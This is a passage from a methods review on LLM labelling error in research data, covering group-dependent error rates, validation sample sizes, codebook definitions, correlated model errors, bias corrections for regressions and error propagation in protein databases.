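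Other studies found no clear differences. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether an LLM disagreed more with annotators from some demographic groups than from others. None of its 21 tests was significant after adjustment for the number of tests. In the dataset with the largest gap, the LLM disagreed with Black annotators on 38% of their labels and with other ethnic groups on 23% to 30%. A study would need more than 500 labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 38% and 27% at the adjusted significance threshold. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that the error rates are equal.

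Equal error rates across groups are most plausible when the task is only to copy a fact. *Bridging the data latency gap* compared the genomic test scores in a cancer registry with the original documents for 472 patients. Mistakes in the registry were largely unrelated to the patients' demographics, neighbourhoods or treatment. These were not model errors, but a model that copies a number from a standard form also has little opportunity to use stereotypes, far less than one that judges whether someone sounds angry.

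### Why a pooled correction fails

Correcting for errors can make a false gap wider if the researcher uses the same error rates for both groups, as happened with groups A and B, where the gap grew from 3.0 points to 3.5. The reason is that a pooled correction divides the recorded gap by a number below 1:

$$\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B = \frac{p_A^* - p_B^*}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

If a model does better than chance but makes some mistakes, a pooled correction, which applies the same error rates to every group, will widen any recorded gap between groups. This is appropriate when equal error rates have shrunk a real difference, but if unequal error rates have created a false difference, the correction makes it larger.

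Over the whole follow-up, the AZURE trial found distant recurrences in 27.6% of the women who received the drug and 28.6% of those who did not. The routine data recorded 34.7% and 30.6%, wrongly suggesting that the drug increased recurrences by 4.1 percentage points. Correcting both groups with the overall sensitivity and specificity gives 30.4% and 25.8%. This increases the false harm to 4.6 points, but the result looks more trustworthy because it has been corrected.

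Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014), in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, examined a health survey of 8,123 American women. The odds of diabetes were 6.06 times as high for obese women when staff measured height and weight, but 5.53 times as high when the women reported their own. Women with diabetes reported their obesity more accurately than the rest. A correction that allowed for this difference gave 6.39, close to the measured 6.06. Three corrections that made wrong assumptions about the two groups' reporting accuracy gave results from about 7.6 to 9.4, all further from 6.06 than the uncorrected 5.53. Johnson and colleagues drew the error rates at random from a plausible range to reflect their uncertainty, but the corrections with wrong assumptions were still inaccurate.

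A pooled correction is safer for a single percentage covering everyone. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) examine this case in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?* Whether the differences between groups still matter depends on how researchers chose the validation sample. If groups A and B are equally large and equally represented in the sample, the average sensitivity gives the correct overall risk of 20%. But if 80% of the checked records come from group B, the pooled sensitivity falls to 0.83, and the corrected overall risk is 21.1%.

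### How many records to check

A small validation sample will usually miss even a large difference in sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only on truly positive records. Checking 100 records from each of groups A and B gives about 20 positives per group. The model will typically catch 19 in group A and 16 in group B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A standard test would find the difference in fewer than a third of such samples. With 500 checked records per group, and so about 100 positives in each, it would find the difference about nine times out of ten.

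For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% level, the number of true positives that experts need to check in each group is roughly

$$m = \frac{7.84\,\left[Se_A(1-Se_A) + Se_B(1-Se_B)\right]}{(Se_A - Se_B)^2}.$$

The same formula works for specificity, with true negatives instead of true positives. The table shows how many randomly chosen records this requires and the false gap each difference would create between groups with the same true risk.

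| Difference between groups | False gap, 20% have the event | Records per group, 20% have the event | False gap, 2% have the event | Records per group, 2% have the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.95 and 0.80 | 3.0 points | 360 | 0.3 points | 3,600 |
| Sensitivity 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.0 points | 2,200 | 0.1 points | 22,000 |
| Specificity 0.98 and 0.96 | 1.6 points | 1,400 | 2.0 points | 1,200 |

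When 2% of patients have the event, a two-point difference in specificity between groups creates a false gap in measured risk as large as the true risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Inflation of type I error rates due to differential misclassification*, studied the effect of such differences using the health records of women who had already had breast cancer. They simulated an exposure that had no effect on whether the cancer returned or a new one developed. With a sensitivity of 85% for everyone, but a specificity of 90% in one group and 80% in the other, tests at the 5% level found a false effect 36% of the time. The rate would be higher in a larger dataset.

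A dataset can be large enough to produce a false finding when the validation sample is too small to reveal its cause. Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 records each, 20% of patients in each group have the event, and the model has equal sensitivity in both groups but a specificity of 0.98 in A and 0.96 in B. The model's labels would show a statistically significant but false gap in event rates about 80% of the time. A validation sample of 500 records per group would detect the difference in specificity less than 40% of the time.

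A non-significant difference in error rates is therefore not a good reason to pool them. With only 100 checked records per group, a researcher who pooled whenever the difference was non-significant would do so most of the time and end up with the wider false gap. It's better to decide in advance to correct each group separately. PPI with 100 checked records per group would give the right gap on average, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 1.4 for 500 per group. The interval from 100 records is wide, but the researcher can allow for different error rates without first proving that they differ.

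**Small groups.** A random sample of the whole collection may include very few people from a minority group. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* checked how well LLMs found COVID-19 symptoms in each race and gender group, using a test set of 299 patients. About 4% of them, or roughly 12 people, were Hispanic. If four of those 12 had a particular symptom, missing it in one person would lower the sensitivity for Hispanic patients by 25 percentage points.

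Flatiron's framework for cancer data, described by Estevez and colleagues, includes a comparison of accuracy across demographic groups. But a test set of 500 patients would contain only about 50 members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Drawing a fixed number of records from each group solves this problem, and DSL can adjust for the unequal chances of selection. The number of groups soon becomes unmanageable, though. Three hospitals, two drugs and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations, and checking 500 records in each would mean 12,000 checks. Researchers should therefore give priority to the groups that the study compares.

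Researchers may not know who belongs to which group. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the team could not compare groups because the data controllers did not allow it to link patients' identities to the documents. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* used software that guesses ethnicity from names. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which tends to make a real difference in accuracy look smaller.

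### Hiding the group from the model

Researchers can remove some cues before the model reads a text. Replacing party names with a neutral word would have prevented the effect in Vallejo Vera and Driggers's experiment, and replacing first names is almost as easy. Running the same texts with the cue swapped, as they and Törnberg did, also helps because it shows how much the cue matters and requires no expert labels.

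But many cues are part of the text itself. A manifesto that mentions climate change in every paragraph probably comes from the Greens, and removing a dialect means rewriting the text, which could change its meaning. Hiding a drug's name may also remove information that the model needs to tell a side effect from a symptom of the disease. Hiding cues also doesn't help when one hospital's notes are shorter or less complete than another's. The swap test misses differences between the groups' real documents too, because it compares two versions of a single document.

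### When checking more records isn't possible

A researcher who can't check enough records can still work out how unequal the errors would have to be to explain a result. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction with a range of plausible error rates. In the running example, the model records a risk of 20.6% in group A and 17.6% in group B. Suppose the researcher is confident that specificity is 0.98 in both groups and that sensitivity is 0.95 in group A, which puts the true risk there at 20%. The corrected risk in group B then depends on the model's sensitivity in that group.

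| Assumed sensitivity in group B | Corrected risk in group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 16.8% | −3.2 points |
| 0.90 | 17.7% | −2.3 points |
| 0.85 | 18.8% | −1.2 points |
| 0.80 | 20.0% | 0.0 points |
| 0.75 | 21.4% | +1.4 points |

*Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a fuller version, probabilistic bias analysis, which allows for random error and uncertainty about the error rates. Johnson and colleagues' results show that the range of assumptions has to include the possibility that the groups really differ. If the researcher can't rule out a sensitivity of 0.80 in group B, they can't conclude from the model's labels that group B's risk is lower.

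## When the reference labels are uncertain

PPI and DSL treat the expert's label as the truth, so they pull an estimate towards what the expert would have recorded, even when that label is wrong. Suppose groups A and B again have the same true risk of 20%, but group B's notes are so brief that the experts miss a tenth of its events. The corrected risks will be about 20% in group A and 18% in group B. Checking more records will narrow the confidence interval around this false gap but won't remove the gap.

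Errors in the reference labels can bias an estimate even when the model's labels are all correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients had an event. If the model labels every patient correctly but the expert who provides the reference labels misses 20 of the events, the model appears to have made 20 false positives. Correcting for these supposed errors lowers the estimated event rate from the true 20% to 18%.

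### Deciding what to measure

Halterman and Keith (2025) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that researchers should settle what they are measuring before they worry about a model's accuracy. Their example is a political scientist who thinks peaceful protests encourage people to vote against the government. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, experts and models will both count riots as protests. Suppose peaceful protests raise the opposition's vote by 2 points, riots lower it by 10, and a fifth of the recorded protests are riots. The estimated effect of a protest will be −0.4 points, which has the wrong sign for peaceful protests.

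Halterman and Keith simulated a similar study with 10,000 model labels and 1,000 expert labels, and corrected the estimates with DSL. The estimates were unbiased when the codebook was complete, but always biased when it left out violence. In the second case, a more accurate model made the estimates more precise but did not remove the bias. The bias was inevitable because the simulation gave riots and peaceful protests opposite effects. Still, the result illustrates how experts can follow a codebook perfectly and give a researcher the wrong labels for the question.

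LLMs make it easier to skip defining the category being labeled. Human coders ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest, but a model given only the word "protest" will label every article even if these questions are unsettled. Halterman and Keith suggest testing a codebook by giving it to two experts who work separately and checking that they agree almost perfectly.

Experts can disagree for several reasons. Sometimes there is a true answer and one of them missed it. Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on records of patients who might have eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic disease of the gullet. Their reference standard was one author's review of the charts. A second reader would probably catch some of that author's mistakes, but not those that both readers make.

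In other cases, both experts are right by their own definitions. For instance, the conflict database ACLED excludes events where the protesters are violent. A dataset on political violence in Pakistan, described in Halterman and Keith's earlier paper *Codebook LLMs* (2024), excludes nonviolent protests. The researcher has to choose the definition that fits the question, because a third expert's vote can't settle this kind of disagreement.

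The text may also not contain the answer. Ketchem and colleagues removed patients whose notes said too little about symptoms to judge whether they had the disease. Removing them makes the reference labels more reliable, but the measured accuracy applies only to patients with fuller notes.

### Competing definitions

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much the choice of definition changes a model's labels. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same texts several times, using definitions from published codebooks and studies. The models could include a text, exclude it, or call it indeterminate. *Definition sensitivity* is the share of texts whose label changes between two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs. Rewording a prompt can also change labels, so the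 researchers paraphrased some of the definitions without changing their rules and measured how many labels changed.

| Concept | Labels that change with a competing definition | Labels that change with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 40–47% | 6–12% |
| Assassination | 40–54% | 12–15% |
| Terrorism | 22–41% | 11–14% |
| Climate contrarianism | 20–30% | 8–12% |
| Fake news | 14–61% | 5–22% |
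| Hate speech | 3–5% | 1–2% |

The ranges cover the three models. In every case, switching to a competing definition changed more labels than paraphrasing the original, so the models were responding to the rules and not only the wording. For example, all three counted a demonstration by about a dozen people outside a high school as a protest under ACLED's definition, which requires three participants, but not under one that requires 50. Gemma labeled between 9% and 69% of 3,249 texts as protests, depending on the definition.

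The figures for protest, assassination and terrorism are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary collection, because the team deliberately included borderline cases. The top of the range for fake news is an artefact, because Claude Sonnet 5 received those texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label.

The low figure for hate speech is misleading in the other direction. Few of the 600 texts counted as hate speech under any definition, so the labels could disagree on only a few texts. But the share Gemma labelled as hate speech ranged from 0.3% to 2.8%, a ninefold difference in the estimated rate.

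Even revising a codebook can change the results. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included labour strikes in its 2021 definition but not in its 2024 one. Switching to the 2024 definition lowered the measured share of protests by 7.3 percentage points with Gemma, 8.5 with Qwen and 1.7 with Claude. A researcher who used each definition for data from its own period could mistake this drop for a decline in protest.

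Mamaev and colleagues had no reference labels, so they can't say how accurately the models applied each definition, but one comparison suggests that the models made some errors. Any text that describes a successful assassination under the Global Terrorism Database's rules should also count when the same rules include failed attempts. Yet under this looser version, the models included only 90% to 96% of the texts they included under the stricter one.

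**Missing information.** Gemma labeled 63% of the protest texts indeterminate under one definition, and included only 9%. If a researcher requires a yes-or-no label, the share of protests could be anything from 9% to 72%, depending on how they label the indeterminate texts. DSL can use an expert panel's majority vote and add the experts' disagreement to the uncertainty. But if an article doesn't give the size of a crowd, the experts don't know it either. Keeping "can't tell" as a separate category and reporting the range would be more honest.

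When several definitions are defensible, the researcher can repeat the analysis with each. Mamaev and colleagues describe how Sambanis did this by hand in 2004 with twelve definitions of civil war. Income and population predicted the start of a war under most of them, while the results for oil, terrain and ethnic diversity depended on the definition. Using an LLM takes far less work, but correcting for its errors still requires separate expert labels for each definition.

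### Does the model follow the definition?

What a model learned in training about a word like "toxic" may conflict with the researcher's definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using nine models and several datasets of online comments that each define toxic or hateful language differently. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech.

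One study asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition labelled that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.62. Memorising the texts did not seem to improve accuracy.

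Better prompts left most mistakes uncorrected. Adding instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the labelling mistakes a model made when given no definition, and 21% of those it made with more than 90% stated confidence. Providing the right definition raised average accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, partly because it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

Some of these stubborn mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. When models labeled other datasets using one dataset's definition of hate speech, their average accuracy was 82.6%, slightly higher than the 82.0% they reached using the datasets' own definitions. This suggests that the human coders hadn't followed the written definitions very closely. The models are also fairly weak by current standards, as most date from 2024.

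These results are compatible with the large effects that Mamaev and colleagues found, because a definition can change many labels without correcting the wrong ones. Narrow definitions lowered the share of comments that the Caltech models labeled toxic by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13 points. A rule about crowd size is also easier to apply than one about what counts as an insult.

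The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong for the dataset. Researchers can use confidence scores to help find doubtful records, but not to detect a wrong definition.

### Annotators who see the model's answers

Showing experts the model's labels might speed up validation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York with the reasons people gave for their decisions about vaccines. Five people read each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and a control group saw none.

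Without help, the annotators chose about 40% of the tags that GPT-4 suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, including when the screen said that they came from an AI. They didn't work any faster, but they felt more confident.

This changed the data as well as the model's apparent quality. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive in the control group, with 4 quotes. In one of the groups that saw GPT-4's tags, it had 19 quotes and tied for second. The 0.32 increase in GPT-4's measured performance was a rise in its average F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79.

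The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. The task was subjective, the unassisted annotators often disagreed with one another, and GPT-4 may have pointed out motives that they missed. Experts might also be harder to sway than crowd workers. But a correction needs a validation sample that is independent of the model, and a sample labeled this way is not. If annotators accept 80% of the model's mistakes, the correction removes only a fifth of the bias. It would reduce the false gap between groups A and B from 3 points to 2.4. The interval would also be too narrow, because the model would seem to make few errors.

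Annotators who see the same model suggestion will tend to agree with each other, so their agreement won't reveal the model's influence. The simplest protection is to hide the model's labels until the experts have finished. Crowd workers may consult a model anyway. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used LLMs to complete tasks.

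### Inferring errors from agreement

If nobody's labels can be trusted, researchers can try to infer each annotator's error rates from how the annotators agree. The classic method is a *latent-class model*, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It treats the true label as hidden and assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. For three models, the probability of a set of yes-or-no answers $y_1, y_2, y_3$ is then

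$$p\prod_{j=1}^{3} Se_j^{\,y_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-y_j} + (1-p)\prod_{j=1}^{3}(1-Sp_j)^{y_j}\,Sp_j^{\,1-y_j}.$$

There are eight possible patterns of answers. Their frequencies add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the true rate $p$ and a sensitivity and specificity for each model. If the models do better than chance, the data are just enough to determine all seven.

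A program starts with a guess about which records are positive and uses it to estimate each model's error rates. It then improves the guess using those rates and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends this method when several models label the same texts and each may have its own biases.

With only two models, the patterns supply three numbers, which are too few to determine five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) still applied the method to two LLMs that classified comments in software code. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and assumed that the models are usually right. The labels and this assumption have to supply the information missing from the agreement between the models.

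Adding models doesn't help if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 patients had a rash, and three models all miss the same 500 because their notes describe the rash in an unusual way. The models make no other errors. Their three columns of labels are identical, so the latent-class model estimates that all three models are perfect and that 15% of patients had a rash. In fact, 20% did, and each model's sensitivity is 75%.

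Shared errors can also make the method choose the wrong label for a single record. Suppose an event had a 50% chance of happening, two 80% accurate models say it happened, and a 90% accurate model says it didn't. If their errors are independent, the odds that it happened are 4 × 4 ÷ 9, or about 1.8 to 1. If the first two models always give the same answer, the second adds no information and the odds fall to 4 ÷ 9, so the event probably didn't happen. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case and proposes a model that accounts for dependence between annotators.

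There is good evidence that real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that, when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the companies had announced no connection between them. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Using better models may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make agreement between models less useful for detecting those that remain.

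Asking one model the same question several times has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents a latent-class model that allows for correlation between repeated answers. This method can work without expert labels under some conditions, but according to the paper, it depends more on correct statistical assumptions than correction with a validation sample does.

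### What can be said without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without any assumption about how the models' errors are related, a researcher can learn nothing about the true rate from their answers alone. If three models all flag the same 15% of patients, they may all be right. But their answers may also be unrelated to the truth, in which case the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Assuming that true cases get at least as many positive answers as false ones doesn't help, because both could still get the same number.

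Outside evidence about accuracy does help, even if it is rough. Suppose a researcher knows only that a model's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity at least $b$. If the model records a rate of $p^*$, the true rate must satisfy

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{p^* + b - 1}{b}\right\} \le p \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p^*}{a}\right\}.$$

In the running example, the model recorded a risk of 20.6% in group A and 17.6% in group B. If its sensitivity is at least 0.75 and its specificity is at least 0.97 in both groups, then, ignoring sampling error, the true risk is between 18.1% and 27.5% in group A and between 15.1% and 23.5% in group B. These ranges overlap, so the researcher can't claim that the risks differ.

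With several models, the researcher can calculate a range from each and keep only the overlap. It's important to record which model gave which answer, because two yeses from the most reliable models are stronger evidence than two from the weakest, and a vote count loses that difference. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied bounds to toxicity labels from three LLMs, using separate accuracy limits for each model roughly halved the width of the range.

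Researchers still need evidence to set the limits on accuracy, usually from a validation sample. Bounds are helpful when that sample is too small or too unreliable to give exact error rates but good enough to rule out very high ones.

### Rebuilding the text from the label

Hansen's Federal Reserve Board paper proposes a check that needs no human labels. An LLM first labels a passage, for example as negative in tone. It then writes many new passages with that label, on a similar topic and in a similar style. The label passes the check if the original is about as similar in meaning to the new passages as they are to one another.

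The procedure has two preliminary tests. When the model labels its own passages, it should recover the label each passage was written for at least 90% of the time. Passages written for different labels must also differ clearly from each other. These tests catch a model that writes positive text regardless of the label.

Hansen tried the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sentences from financial news. For sentences on which human annotators had all agreed, 82% of labels passed, and the model agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. For sentences with low agreement, the figures were 68% and 65%. When the model labelled a sentence positive and people labelled it neutral, about half of the labels passed. Hansen thinks the model's labels reflected implications for share prices that the annotators missed, which is plausible for some of the examples.

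The test can't detect a model that misinterprets a label in the same way when it writes text and when it classifies text. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the two errors would have to cancel out exactly, but the Caltech results make it seem less unlikely. A model that treats all swearing as toxic will probably write toxic comments full of swearing, then label other comments with swearing as toxic. It could pass every test while using a different definition from the researcher's.

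The method is more useful for spotting doubtful labels. For instance, it rejected Claude's mistaken claim that a passage from a bank's annual report discussed investments. But it also rejects some sensible labels, and it doesn't supply the error rates for each group that are needed for a correction.

Ludwig and colleagues would ask a researcher without a validation sample whether any procedure, at least in principle, would produce labels the researcher trusts. If so, Ludwig and colleagues see no good substitute for applying it to a small sample. If not, the researcher could define the concept as whatever a particular model produces with a particular prompt. The labels would then be correct by definition, but a new model would measure a different concept, and readers would have little reason to care about either. Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing the model's labels with experts' labels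 and studying where they differ, which may help the researcher work out what the concept should mean.

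## How errors travel when datasets and papers are reused

People who analyse a dataset may not have access to good reference labels for it, even when those labels exist. Sondhi describes a common arrangement in medical research in which a company uses AI to extract variables from patient records, checks a sample against expert labels, and delivers the dataset to outside researchers. The researchers receive the model's labels and a few accuracy figures, such as the sensitivity and specificity of each yes-or-no variable, but the company keeps the checked records. Researchers also lack the reference labels when a university team posts a table of model labels online and reports only an F1 score.

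The later researcher can't use PPI, DSL or the likelihood methods, because they all need individual records with both kinds of label. The researcher can still use the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct a single percentage, given a sensitivity and a specificity, but those figures are not enough to correct a regression with several extracted variables.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose a company extracts from hospital notes whether each patient's infection was severe and whether the patient received oxygen. Half of the infections are severe. Hospitals give oxygen to 80% of patients with severe infections and 20% of the others. A severe infection adds 10 days to a hospital stay, and oxygen does not affect its length.

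Two extraction systems each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for both variables. One makes its mistakes in the two variables independently. The other makes them in the same records, so it gets both variables right or both wrong. A regression of length of stay on the two extracted variables gives these results:

| | True effect | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe infection | 10 days | 7.2 days | 8.0 days |
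| Oxygen | 0 days | 2.0 days | 0.0 days |

The systems also have the same precision and F1 score for each variable, so they would look identical in any standard accuracy report. A researcher using data from the first system would conclude that oxygen keeps patients in hospital for two extra days. When that system mislabels a severe infection as mild, it usually still records the oxygen correctly, so the regression's estimate for oxygen includes part of the effect of the missed severity. In the second system, the oxygen label is wrong whenever the severity label is, so it adds no information about severity beyond the severity label.

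### Correcting a regression from summary figures

Sondhi's method, published in July 2026, lets the researcher correct such a regression without seeing the checked records. It applies to the Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event such as death. A Cox coefficient is the logarithm of a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events happen in two groups among patients who have not yet had one.

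The company first uses its validation sample to compute the matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which relates the true covariates to the extracted ones. The researcher fits an ordinary Cox model to the extracted data, which gives the uncorrected coefficients $\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}^*$, and then calculates

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}_{\text{corr}} = (\hat{\mathbf{B}}^\top)^{-1}\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}^*.$$

With one variable, the correction divides the uncorrected coefficient by the slope. Suppose metastatic cancer is present in 90% of the patients a model records as having it and in 5% of those it records as not having it. The slope is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the researcher's uncorrected coefficient is 0.51, the corrected one is 0.51 ÷ 0.85 = 0.60. The estimated hazard of death for patients with metastatic cancer rises from 1.67 to 1.82 times that of other patients.

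With several variables, the matrix also removes effects that have leaked from one variable to another. The same algebra applies to the linear regression in the oxygen example, where the matrix for the system with independent mistakes is

$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.20 \\ 0.20 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the recorded effects of 7.2 and 2.0 days by its inverse gives back 10 and 0, apart from rounding.

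The confidence interval has to widen too. If the uncorrected coefficient for metastatic cancer has a standard error of 0.085, dividing by the slope raises it to 0.100. The slope is also an estimate, so Sondhi adds a second term for its uncertainty. If the company checked 300 records and the model had recorded metastatic cancer in 90 of them, this term would raise the standard error only to about 0.103. The term matters more when the validation sample is small or the effect is large.

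Sondhi tested the correction on simulated data with 1,500 patients in the study and 300 in the validation sample. Four covariates had extraction errors that tended to occur in the same patients. The table gives average estimates over 500 repetitions.

| Covariate | True coefficient | Uncorrected | Corrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First continuous | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 4% | 98% |
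| Second continuous | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.38 | 94% | 99% |
| First yes-or-no | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 4% | 94% |
| Second yes-or-no | −0.35 | −0.23 | −0.34 | 50% | 95% |

The correction removed most of the bias from three of the coefficients. It made the second coefficient slightly worse because that estimate happened to be nearly right already. Intervals calculated as if the matrix were known exactly contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time, so a company that releases the matrix should also release the figures needed to calculate its uncertainty.

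### When the summary figures mislead

The method assumes non-differential error, meaning that the model's mistakes in the covariates don't depend on the outcome. This assumption often fails for clinical notes, because a doctor may write about a patient differently after the patient has deteriorated.

Suppose half of the patients have a severe infection, severity has no effect on the risk of death, and 20% of all patients die. Among survivors, the model's sensitivity and specificity for severity are both 90%. Among patients who died, sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 80% because their notes sound grimmer. Patients whom the model records as severe will then appear to have a risk of death 4.8 percentage points higher than the others. Dividing by the slope from the validation sample, 0.79, raises this false gap to 6.1 points, much as a pooled correction would.

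The company could detect this by comparing the model's sensitivity and specificity between patients who died and patients who survived. Sondhi's recommended list of summary figures doesn't include that comparison. No company can anticipate every outcome that later researchers will study, but the list should include the comparison for common outcomes at least.

The slope is also lower when a condition is rare, so a slope estimated in one group of patients may not apply to another. Suppose half of the patients in a hospital-wide validation sample have severe infections, which gives a slope of 0.80. If only a tenth of outpatients have severe infections, a researcher studying them would need a slope of 0.49. Using 0.80 instead would give a coefficient about 61% of its true size.

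Selecting patients by an extracted variable causes a related problem. If a researcher studies only the patients the model recorded as having diabetes, the sample includes some people without diabetes and leaves out some who have it. Sondhi's method does not cover this common kind of study.

**Adding or dropping variables.** The matrix fits only one set of variables. In the oxygen example, a researcher who left oxygen out of the regression would need a slope of 0.80 for severity, not 0.72. The researcher can work out the matrix for any smaller set from the figures on Sondhi's list, but not for a set with a variable that the company never included, such as a drug from a separate prescription database.

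Sondhi also assumes a straight-line relationship between the extracted and true values. This assumption always holds for a single yes-or-no variable, but usually holds only approximately when there are several. When Sondhi simulated curved relationships, the corrected intervals for yes-or-no covariates covered the true value 86% to 88% of the time, even with the mildest curvature. The corrected estimates were still closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones.

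Finally, the method requires correct event dates and correct records of who had an event. Sondhi explains that if the model misses events at the same rate for everyone, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. False events pull the coefficients towards zero, and dating errors that vary between patients also bias them. A dataset in which an LLM also extracted cancer progression therefore needs a different correction, which Sondhi leaves to future work.

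### Errors copied from entry to entry

Biologists have dealt for decades with reused labels that nobody can trace. Laboratories can sequence a protein far faster than they can test what it does, so for most proteins in public databases, software copies the function from the entry of a closely similar protein. A wrong label can then spread to new entries, which become sources for further copies.

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured labelling errors in 37 families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose families whose function depends on known features of the protein, so they could check whether each entry had the features its label implied. In three databases that relied largely on automatic labelling, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across the six larger groups containing these families. In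 Swiss-Prot, where curators review entries by hand, the rate was close to zero for most families.

Wrong labels became more common as the data grew. In one of the databases, about 40% of the sequences from these families submitted in 2005 were mislabeled, compared with almost none of those submitted in 1993. In these difficult families, closely related proteins carry out different reactions, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general.

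One of the wrong entries shows how an error probably spread. It was labeled mandelate racemase, but its sequence had the features of a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 other very similar sequences with the same wrong label. Someone who searched the database would see a dozen entries with the same label, even though they may all come from one mistake. The entries didn't include the sources of their labels, so nobody could confirm how the error had spread or trace it to correct each copy.

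Corrections were also rare at the source. When Schnoes and colleagues later looked up 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still had the same label. The database was partly an archive of what scientists had submitted, and only the submitters could change their entries.

Users can also turn missing information into false information. Biologists classify enzymes with a four-part code, and leave the last part blank when they know the type of reaction but not the exact one. According to earlier work cited in *ENZYMAP*, the pathway database KEGG linked genes with incomplete codes to reactions that matched the known parts. Of 135 such genes from the bacterium *E. coli*, 58 were linked to the wrong reactions.

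Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* describes laboratory tests of 122 proteins from one enzyme class, and estimates that at least 78% of the sequences in that class may be mislabeled. *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning* reports that people have thoroughly reviewed less than 0.3% of the more than 253 million sequences in UniProt, the main protein database.

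Machine learning could fill this gap, but it can also add errors much faster. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked the DeepECTransformer system's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins whose function was supposedly unknown.

| Experts' verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
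| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 |

A database that imported all 453 predictions would have gained three correct new functions and 245 that were probably wrong. Software would not have flagged many of the mistakes. For example, the system labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a plausible function for a bacterial protein, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol. It also labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, though none resembles one. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the system tends to fall back on labels common in its training data. Newer systems may do better, but a later user could only tell whether a label came from one if the database recorded which system produced it.

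### An invented disease in the literature

False claims can spread through published papers in a similar way. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly darkens the skin around the eyes, to see whether chatbots would repeat it. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that had not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*.

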